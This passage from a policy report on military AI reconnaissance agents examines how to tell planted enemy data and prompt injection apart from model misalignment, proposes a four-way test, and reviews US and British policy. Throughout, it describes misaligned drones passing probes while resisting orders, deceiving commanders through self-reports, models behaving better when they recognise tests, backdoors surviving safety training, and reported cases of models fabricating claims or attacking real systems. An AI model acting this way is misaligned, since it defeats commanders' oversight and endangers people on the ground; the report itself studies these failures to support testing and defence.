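The agreement measure relies entirely on the confidence the drone reports. The checkpoint measure records only that a checkpoint took place, though it looks more objective because an outside clock can time it. The drone writes the summary the commander confirms, so a false summary delivered on time would score full marks if the commander accepted it. The measure of understanding of orders uses the drone's actions and, where available, its written reasoning. It comes from tests before deployment, and Sahoo doesn't explain how anybody would update it during a flight.

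The commander can measure the effect of corrections from outside the drone by comparing the order with a record of where the sensors pointed. The same record shows whether drones respond to probes. The budget can also be measured from outside, provided something other than the drone keeps count. An enemy may still be able to falsify outside measurements, for example by spoofing the drone's position.

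Probes are less effective against a misaligned model than they seem. If a drone's goal is to keep watching a target, adjusting a spare sensor on request doesn't interfere with that goal. The drone may therefore pass every probe, even if it doesn't recognise them as probes, and resist only the orders that conflict with its goal.

Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. If the commander learns about the drone mainly from the drone itself, a misaligned model can break that loop at the sensing step. Displaying the drone's self-reported measures separately from outside measures would help. If the drone reports that it accepts the correction while its sensors stay on the target, that mismatch is the best in-flight clue that deception about the target isn't the only problem. It isn't proof, because the enemy could also have planted an instruction that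 made an aligned drone hide what it was doing.

### Deceived, misaligned or both

After the mission, reviewers identify the false feed as the root cause. They treat the drone's partial obedience as a calibration issue that stricter certification would solve. Sahoo's list of possible causes includes design deficiencies and combinations of causes, but the reviewers never consider whether the model was pursuing a different goal.

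Reading the logs more carefully may not settle the matter. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Misattribution Gap* that any log left by an agent with a poisoned memory could also have come from a misaligned agent with a clean memory. They tested three methods of reading logs on 64 failures known to come from poisoned memory. One method attributed every failure to the model, another attributed half of them to the model, and the third was inconclusive in every case.

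Re-running the agents worked much better. Ahad and colleagues removed stored documents one at a time until the failure stopped. This identified the document responsible in 21 of the 24 attack scenarios where they could reproduce the failure, with no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios. In the other three attacks, the model kept producing the forbidden details from other material it had accumulated. But every failure in the study began with bad data, so the results show how easily investigators blame a sound model and provide little evidence of how well they would recognise a misaligned one.

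A drone's recovery after a reset is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that the commander, having seen the half-obeyed order, thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is misaligned. Suppose also that a sound drone recovers after a reset 90 per cent of the time and a misaligned one 50 per cent of the time. The drone recovers, so:

P(misaligned, given recovery) = (0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.058

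The probability that the drone is misaligned falls only to about 6 per cent. If the drone had failed to recover, the probability would have risen to about 36 per cent. These inputs are invented, and the 50 per cent may make recovery look more informative than it is. If a misaligned drone misbehaves only when it has a target to watch, it might recover just as often as a sound one, and the commander would learn nothing from its recovery.

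Controlled replay could do better. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes finding the step that caused a failure by rerunning that step many times and measuring how much the outcomes shift, though its evidence so far comes from synthetic cases. *CARE* (2026), which concerns customer-service agents, varies the model, its instructions and its tools separately, and labels a failure "multi-cause or unknown" when replay can't isolate the cause. The review in Sahoo's mission could use a similar label.

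For the drone, investigators would replay the moment of the order with and without the false data, first on the drone's own model and then on one they had better reason to trust. To do this, they need a record of what was in the drone's context. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) advises collecting the most short-lived evidence first, including the context. A belief reset overwrites part of that evidence, so the system should save a copy first. The paper also notes that an organisation using somebody else's model can usually examine logs and replay the parts it controls, but can't inspect the model itself. A brigade could therefore discover that the model contributed to the problem but still need the developer to find out why.

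Anthropic has already changed a diagnosis in this way, after Claude attacked real systems during tests that it had been told were simulated. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around the model. By September, after re-running the models with edited evidence, Anthropic had concluded that misalignment was also involved. It also admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed. No enemy planted the false premise, but this is the closest real parallel to a drone that is both misinformed and misaligned.

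### Choosing a remedy

If false data caused the problem, the army should remove the source, warn everyone else who uses it and find out how the enemy got in. If misalignment caused it, the army has to withdraw the model from every unit that uses it, including units the enemy has never reached. Ahad and colleagues give the example of a company that retrains its model after a data violation, only for the violation to return one reporting cycle later because the planted document is still in memory. An army could make the opposite mistake by removing the false data and sending the same misaligned model back to the river.

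When both causes are present, the first repair may look like a complete success. In a hypothetical set of replays, the drone's model lingers on the target in 60 of 100 runs with the false data and in 5 of 100 without it. A trusted model lingers in 10 of 100 with the data and in none without it. Removing the feed therefore cuts the rate from 60% to 5%, and replacing the model cuts it from 60% to 10%. Investigators who tried either remedy first would see a large improvement and might well close the case. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that blaming the wrong cause misdirects the response to an incident, and recommends detailed internal records of which stored information and sources shaped an action.

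A 6 per cent chance of misalignment doesn't automatically justify withdrawing a model, because withdrawing a sound one also does harm. At 6 per cent, withdrawal makes sense only if keeping a misaligned model in service would do more than about 16 times as much harm as withdrawing a sound one. At 36 per cent, the threshold falls to about 1.8 times. The army might accept a 6 per cent risk for drones that only watch a river, but it should be much more reluctant if artillery fires on what they report.

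The army doesn't have to choose immediately. It can cut the feed, take the half-obeying drone off the mission and confine other drones with the same model to reversible actions while investigators run the replays.

### The commander's responsibility

Sahoo's framework assigns duties to developers, procurement agencies, national regulators and international bodies as well as commanders. Commanders set the budgets, attend the checkpoints, respond to alerts, override the drones and start the review, which is a lot to ask of them during an operation. If the display showed all six measures for each of eight drones, they would have 48 readings to follow. Sahoo accepts that the burden on operators needs study.

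Sahoo goes too far in writing that command responsibility "collapses when orders do not change outcomes". At 28 minutes the commander may be unable to make one drone obey, but still decides whether to keep it flying and whether to trust its reports. By 45 minutes the commander also knows that the drone only partly obeyed a direct order. If the commander then returns it to normal operations, it is fair to ask for their reasons, even though nobody yet knows why the drone behaved as it did.

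That uncertainty will probably be normal. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) rated the evidence on recent AI incidents in a table with 16 entries. They were highly confident that an AI agent had carried out the actions in 13 entries, but highly confident about the reason in only one, which concerned pricing experiments. They also separate responsibility for preventing the next failure from blame and legal liability. A commander can take responsibility for prevention before the cause is known.

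cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from a European think tank, argues that military use of language models creates accountability gaps that existing law cannot close. In this mission the most obvious gap is organisational. The commander at the river can cut a feed and ground a drone, but probably can't withdraw the model from other brigades, whose commanders may never hear about the half-obeyed order. Someone above them needs both the report and the authority to act on it.

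That person also has to expect the enemy to exploit the procedure. If one half-obeyed order were enough to ground every drone with the same model, an enemy could disable the fleet by deceiving a single sound drone. Temporary restrictions followed by replay would make this tactic less effective, as long as the replays take hours rather than weeks.

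## Testing for both threats and what official policy requires

Replaying a failed mission can separate the effects of false data from those of misalignment, but an army could make much the same comparison before it fields an agent. None of the main American laws and policies on military AI explicitly requires this comparison, although several require part of it.

### A test with four combinations

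Engineers would train two versions of one model on simulated searches for artillery. The sound version is rewarded for finding the battery. The flawed version flies the same missions but is rewarded for any confirmed sighting, so it learns to seek out trucks instead. The two should be about equally good at recognising a gun, because otherwise a difference in skill would be mistaken for a difference in goals.

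The hostile inputs are planted instructions and false position reports, mixed into ordinary intercepts. For the clean inputs, engineers replace each hostile message with a harmless one of the same length. They run both versions of the agent on the same missions with the same permissions, once with each set of inputs. To test whether a defence still works, they repeat all four combinations with it switched on.

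The main result is the share of missions in which the battery goes unobserved. Engineers should take it from the simulator's own record, not from the agent's report, and should settle on it before the first run. If they looked through six unrelated measures afterwards, each with a 5 per cent chance of showing an interaction that wasn't there, they would have about a one in four chance of finding at least one. Other measures can still help to explain the main result:

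| Measure | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| How often the agent obeys a planted instruction | The flaw weakens resistance to hostile requests |
| How often decoys alone draw the drone away | Enemy activity brings out a hidden tendency |
| How often the agent accepts a correction, with and without a false report | False data makes the model harder to correct |
| How often a claim keeps its source when the agent passes it on | The model helps enemy content to spread |
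| How often investigators who don't know which version flew name the right cause | An attack gives misconduct an innocent explanation |

Suppose that each combination gets 1,000 missions, and that the battery goes unobserved at the following rates, all of them invented:

| Model and inputs | No filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, clean | 1% | 1% |
| Flawed, clean | 6% | 6% |
| Sound, hostile | 4% | 2% |
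| Flawed, hostile | 18% | 15% |

If the two threats acted independently, they would together produce a rate of 8.8 per cent without the filter, after a correction for ordinary errors. The measured rate is 18 per cent, so the interaction adds about 9.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points at 95 per cent confidence. With only 100 missions per combination, the margin would be nearly 10 points and the same result could be chance.

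The filter's results should matter even more to a buyer. Hostile inputs add 3 points of harm to the sound version, and the filter removes 2 of them. They add 12 points to the flawed version, and the filter removes only 3. So a filter that stopped two-thirds of the added harm in its maker's tests would stop only a quarter of it in an agent that prefers trucks. A real test might find no such drop, and the army could then rely on the maker's figures with much more confidence.

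### How many runs are enough

If an agent completes n independent missions without a failure, the highest true failure rate p that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence satisfies:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

After 300 missions without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, because 0.99^300 ≈ 0.049. For n clean missions, the limit is about 3 ÷ n, so ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean missions, and one in ten thousand takes about 30,000. Even at a 1 per cent failure rate, ten brigades that each flew three missions a day would have a failure roughly every three days.

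The calculation assumes that every run is an independent trial. If engineers use 30 hostile messages ten times each, and each message either always works or never does, the 300 runs amount to only 30 trials and the limit rises to about 9.5 per cent. Reusing one flawed model causes a similar problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models with the same recipe, and the models differed so much that engineers would learn little about the others from 300 runs of a single copy. Engineers should therefore train several flawed copies and spread the missions across them.

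The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. An enemy will keep using the messages that work rather than choose them at random. Meta-SecAlign stopped nearly all fixed attacks but failed in most cases once attackers could revise their attempts. So the army also needs a red team, a group that plays the enemy, with the same amount of time to attack each version. This exercise doesn't give a neat statistical limit, but if the team broke the flawed version in an afternoon and needed a month for the sound one, that would suggest the flaw makes the agent easier to attack.

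### Models that recognise tests

In some of Anthropic's alignment tests in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with under 10 per cent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. CNAS, which reports both figures, adds that Sonnet 4.5 became more prone to misaligned behaviour when Anthropic inhibited the parts of the model associated with that awareness. Both models are now old, but newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Astra, may also behave better in tests because they recognise them as tests.

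An agent that recognises tests more often in some conditions than in others distorts a four-way test more than one that recognises them equally often in all conditions. Suppose the flawed version diverts the drone in 20 per cent of the missions it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. Planted messages look contrived, so it suspects a test in 80 per cent of hostile missions but only 10 per cent of clean ones. The test would then measure diversion rates of 4 per cent with hostile inputs and 18 per cent with clean ones, and the enemy's messages would appear to make the agent safer.

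Engineers can reduce this effect by inserting the hostile messages into recorded traffic from real exercises. They can also count how often the model writes that it suspects a test in each combination, though it may suspect one without writing so. Realistic material can expose misconduct. According to CNAS, when OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations representative of real use, the model sometimes knowingly invented facts and citations or claimed to have done things it had not.

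The model's written reasoning is useful in testing, but the army shouldn't use it to decide whether the model passes. CNAS warns that if government buyers punish misaligned reasoning, developers may train their models to stop writing such reasoning down without fixing the misalignment.

### Flaws made for the test

A deliberately flawed model may also be a poor copy of a naturally misaligned one. Anthropic's researchers once trained models with backdoors. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the backdoors survived further safety training. A preference for trucks that came from a carelessly designed reward might be easier to remove than such a backdoor, or harder to find because it has no single trigger. Researchers can't determine this by studying backdoors alone.

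The army could therefore test models with several kinds of flaw. One might have a planted backdoor, another might have been trained on the wrong reward, and a third might be a model that its developer had already caught misbehaving. If hostile inputs made all three much worse, they would probably do the same to a model with a natural flaw. If they affected only the backdoored model, the army would learn little about the trucks from the test.

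CNAS recommends an exercise whose results don't depend on whether an artificial flaw resembles a natural one. People play the misaligned model, with the access it would have, such as the ability to send emails or open code repositories, and look for ways to cause harm that the safeguards would miss. This shows what a misaligned model could do, but not how often one would do it. CNAS doesn't ask for a second team to play the enemy in the same exercise, but adding one would be the obvious way to cover the joint threat.

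Even a perfect test would not measure how likely the army's own model is to have the flaw. If that chance were 5 per cent, the invented rates above would give an average of 4.7 per cent under attack (0.05 × 18 + 0.95 × 4), only slightly worse than the sound model's 4 per cent. But because every brigade uses the same model, either all of them would face a rate of 4 per cent or all of them would face 18.

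### The Pentagon's strategy

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026). He wrote that the department must accept "imperfect alignment" because moving too slowly is the greater risk. He didn't define alignment, but CNAS points to a lexicon in which the Pentagon's AI office defines it as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values. That definition is looser than one based on whether a model does what its operators intend.

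So the strategy does address misalignment, but as an acceptable risk. Hegseth didn't discuss hostile inputs to the department's own models, at least in the unclassified text. He called for removing "blockers" to test and evaluation, which could mean either quicker tests or fewer of them, and he set up a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also ordered the department to arrange for its forces to get the latest models within 30 days of public release. The Navy has since repeated the trade-off between speed and alignment in its own strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

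### What Congress required

The board cannot waive an act of Congress, which makes the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2026 more important. The NDAA is the annual law on defence policy, and the 2026 act took effect three weeks before Hegseth signed the strategy.

Congress dealt most directly with hostile inputs in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). It gave the department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a security policy that addresses "adversarial prompt injection", tampering with models, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The policy must also set standards for testing and monitoring against corruption and unauthorised manipulation. This wording covers a planted backdoor but not a preference for trucks that nobody planted.

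*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) concerns a security framework for defence AI, which the department must also apply to contractors. The framework must cover insider threats, data poisoning and adversarial tampering, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*. A lawyer who accepted Pistillo and colleagues' view of AI models as insiders could argue that misalignment counts as an insider threat, though Congress probably had people in mind.

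The main requirement to test models is in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). A team under the Pentagon's AI chief must write a standard method for assessing models by 1 June 2027, and the department must assess every "major" AI system by 1 January 2028. The method must cover performance, testing procedures, ethical principles and security. Congress didn't mention prompt injection or misalignment, but it let the team add any other elements it considers appropriate, so the team could require a four-way test without a new law.

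The brigade's agent might not be assessed at all, because it might not count as a major system, which must have at least 500 users a year in the department. Ten brigades with 20 users each would have only 200. The number of users is a poor measure of risk for an agent that can move aircraft. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems, with the most serious consequences, might be available to only a few people.

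*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) set up a committee of senior officials to plan for AI more advanced than today's. The committee's work includes humans' ability to override AI, which matters if a model resists correction, and the use of AI by America's adversaries. The section doesn't mention the separate problem of an adversary writing messages for an American agent to read. The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June 2026 that the committee had met, and note that it has no staff or budget of its own.

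*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* applies only to the intelligence agencies. Their chief AI officer must set standards for testing models in proportion to risk, including for safety and trustworthiness. The officer must also set standards for secure computing environments where agencies can test a model before they buy it. These environments would suit a joint test of both threats well, because the agencies could use real intercepts there. But the common uses Congress listed, machine translation and recognising objects in images, don't involve an agent that acts.

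### The weapons directive and the June memorandum

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* is older and comes closer to addressing the joint threat. The 2012 version, which FAS quotes, lists both software errors and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure the rules are meant to prevent. The department revised the directive in January 2023 but left its core unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The 2023 text calls for realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, and for weapons that complete engagements in line with their commanders' intentions. A tester who applied both provisions together would check whether an enemy's countermeasures can make a weapon act against those intentions. That would cover only half of a four-way test, because nothing requires the tester to include a model with a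 known flaw.

A larger problem is that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out this gap and want the Pentagon to extend the directive to close it. For now, an agent that reads intercepts and sends an unarmed drone to look at a quarry probably falls outside the directive, even if artillery fires on what the drone finds.

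In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered an update to the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy by 3 September. Ten days after the signing, Vincent (2026), in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, reported that a senator had asked how the new version would deal with AI targeting recommendations. No revised text appears to be public.

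The memorandum has the broadest language of any of these policies. According to the summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), it requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Robustness should cover an enemy's messages, and steerability should cover a model that drifts towards trucks. Agencies must also test their systems for security and reliability, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Trump didn't specify that they should test with both problems present.

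The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) states that anyone, including a commercial supplier, needs prior approval to disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. This protects a brigade from losing its agent mid-battle because of a contract dispute. But a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in its model would also have to wait for approval before fixing it, so the Pentagon needs someone who can grant approval within hours.

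SABER, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is building a red team to attack battlefield AI systems. It studies what an adversary can do to a system, so it covers hostile inputs but not misalignment that arose in training. The team could test both threats together if it were given a misaligned model to attack.

| Policy or programme | Hostile inputs | Misalignment | Both together |
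|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 strategy | Not addressed | Accepted as a risk | No |
| Section 1512 | Yes, by name | Planted flaws only | No |
| Section 1533 | Under general security rules | Possibly, under general testing | No, but the team could add it |
| Section 1535 | Adversaries' own use of AI | Through human override | No |
| Section 6603 | Under general safety standards | Under general safety standards | No |
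| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, for weapons | As failure to follow commanders' intentions | Implied at most |
| June memorandum | As robustness and security | As steerability | No |
| SABER | Yes | No | No |

### Britain and the 2027 act

British policy, like US policy, is worded generally. Britain's Ministry of Defence published ethical principles for military AI in 2022, one of which requires systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. That requirement is broad enough to cover both a misaligned model and an enemy who feeds it hostile inputs, but testers would have to think of combining the two themselves.

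NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's bill for the 2027 American defence act would write some of the weapons directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the House's bill would give the department a year to update its policy and require it to identify the commanders responsible for each use of force. They add that the bills contain provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department. If one office received both kinds of report, it might notice that an agent behaving strangely was also under attack.

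Congress had passed none of this by mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) says the act's future is uncertain after the Democrats won the midterm elections.

### CNAS and the case for speed

CNAS accepts that the Pentagon is right to act urgently, but argues that a lack of trust will soon limit what armed forces can do with AI more than the models' abilities will. An agent that could run a cyber operation by itself is useless to a commander who doesn't trust it to do so, so the country that can rely on its systems will get more out of them. CNAS also doubts that the market will make systems this reliable, because developers compete on visible performance and outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has done enough work on alignment.

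CNAS therefore wants the government to treat alignment as a separate question from ordinary reliability when it buys and tests models. The government would hire people who know the research, build realistic test environments like the ranges where armies practise cyber warfare, and pay for independent evaluators. CNAS also suggests buying from at least two developers, so that one flaw can't affect every system and one company's model can check another's. Because buyers may not be able to find a flaw by examining the finished model, it also wants cryptographic methods that let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing trade secrets.

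Hegseth's reasons for haste are also serious. He sees military AI as a race in which the side that learns faster wins, and he argues that forces can't work with models that are months or years old. Feedback from operators within days should improve a system more than years of paperwork. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the Pentagon's drive for autonomous weapons, make a similar case in a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They promise that exercises and combat performance will determine which systems grow and that no system "will be declared ready on paper". Field use also gives a model fewer signs that it might be in a test, an advantage they don't claim.

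The timetable leaves little time for the tests that Congress ordered. West and Strasiser's programme is due to produce a new Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027, three months before the Pentagon has to finish its first assessments. The Army plans to speed up fielding of autonomous reconnaissance and target acquisition by fiscal year 2028, which begins on the same day, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent reported on 2 December 2026, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the programme's leaders had set further near-term deadlines.

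Learning in the field works when failures are visible and the army can survive them. Someone will complain about a bad summary of a supply report, but nobody will notice a false report that the quarry is empty until the guns open fire. Hegseth also wants to judge AI projects mainly by how much people use them and by their effect on missions. The agent that prefers trucks could do very well on such measures because it would steadily report confirmed sightings. CNAS has the better argument for any agent that moves aircraft or supplies targets, while the Pentagon can reasonably deploy office agents first and learn from their mistakes.

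A joint test also doesn't have to be slow. Testing four combinations, each with and without a defence, would take 24,000 simulated missions at 3,000 per setup. If each mission took an hour and 100 could run at once, the army would finish in ten days, within the 30 that Hegseth allows for a new model. Getting a flawed version to test is harder, because the army usually can't retrain a commercial model without its developer's help. The Pentagon could use its contracts to require developers to supply a flawed version with each new model.
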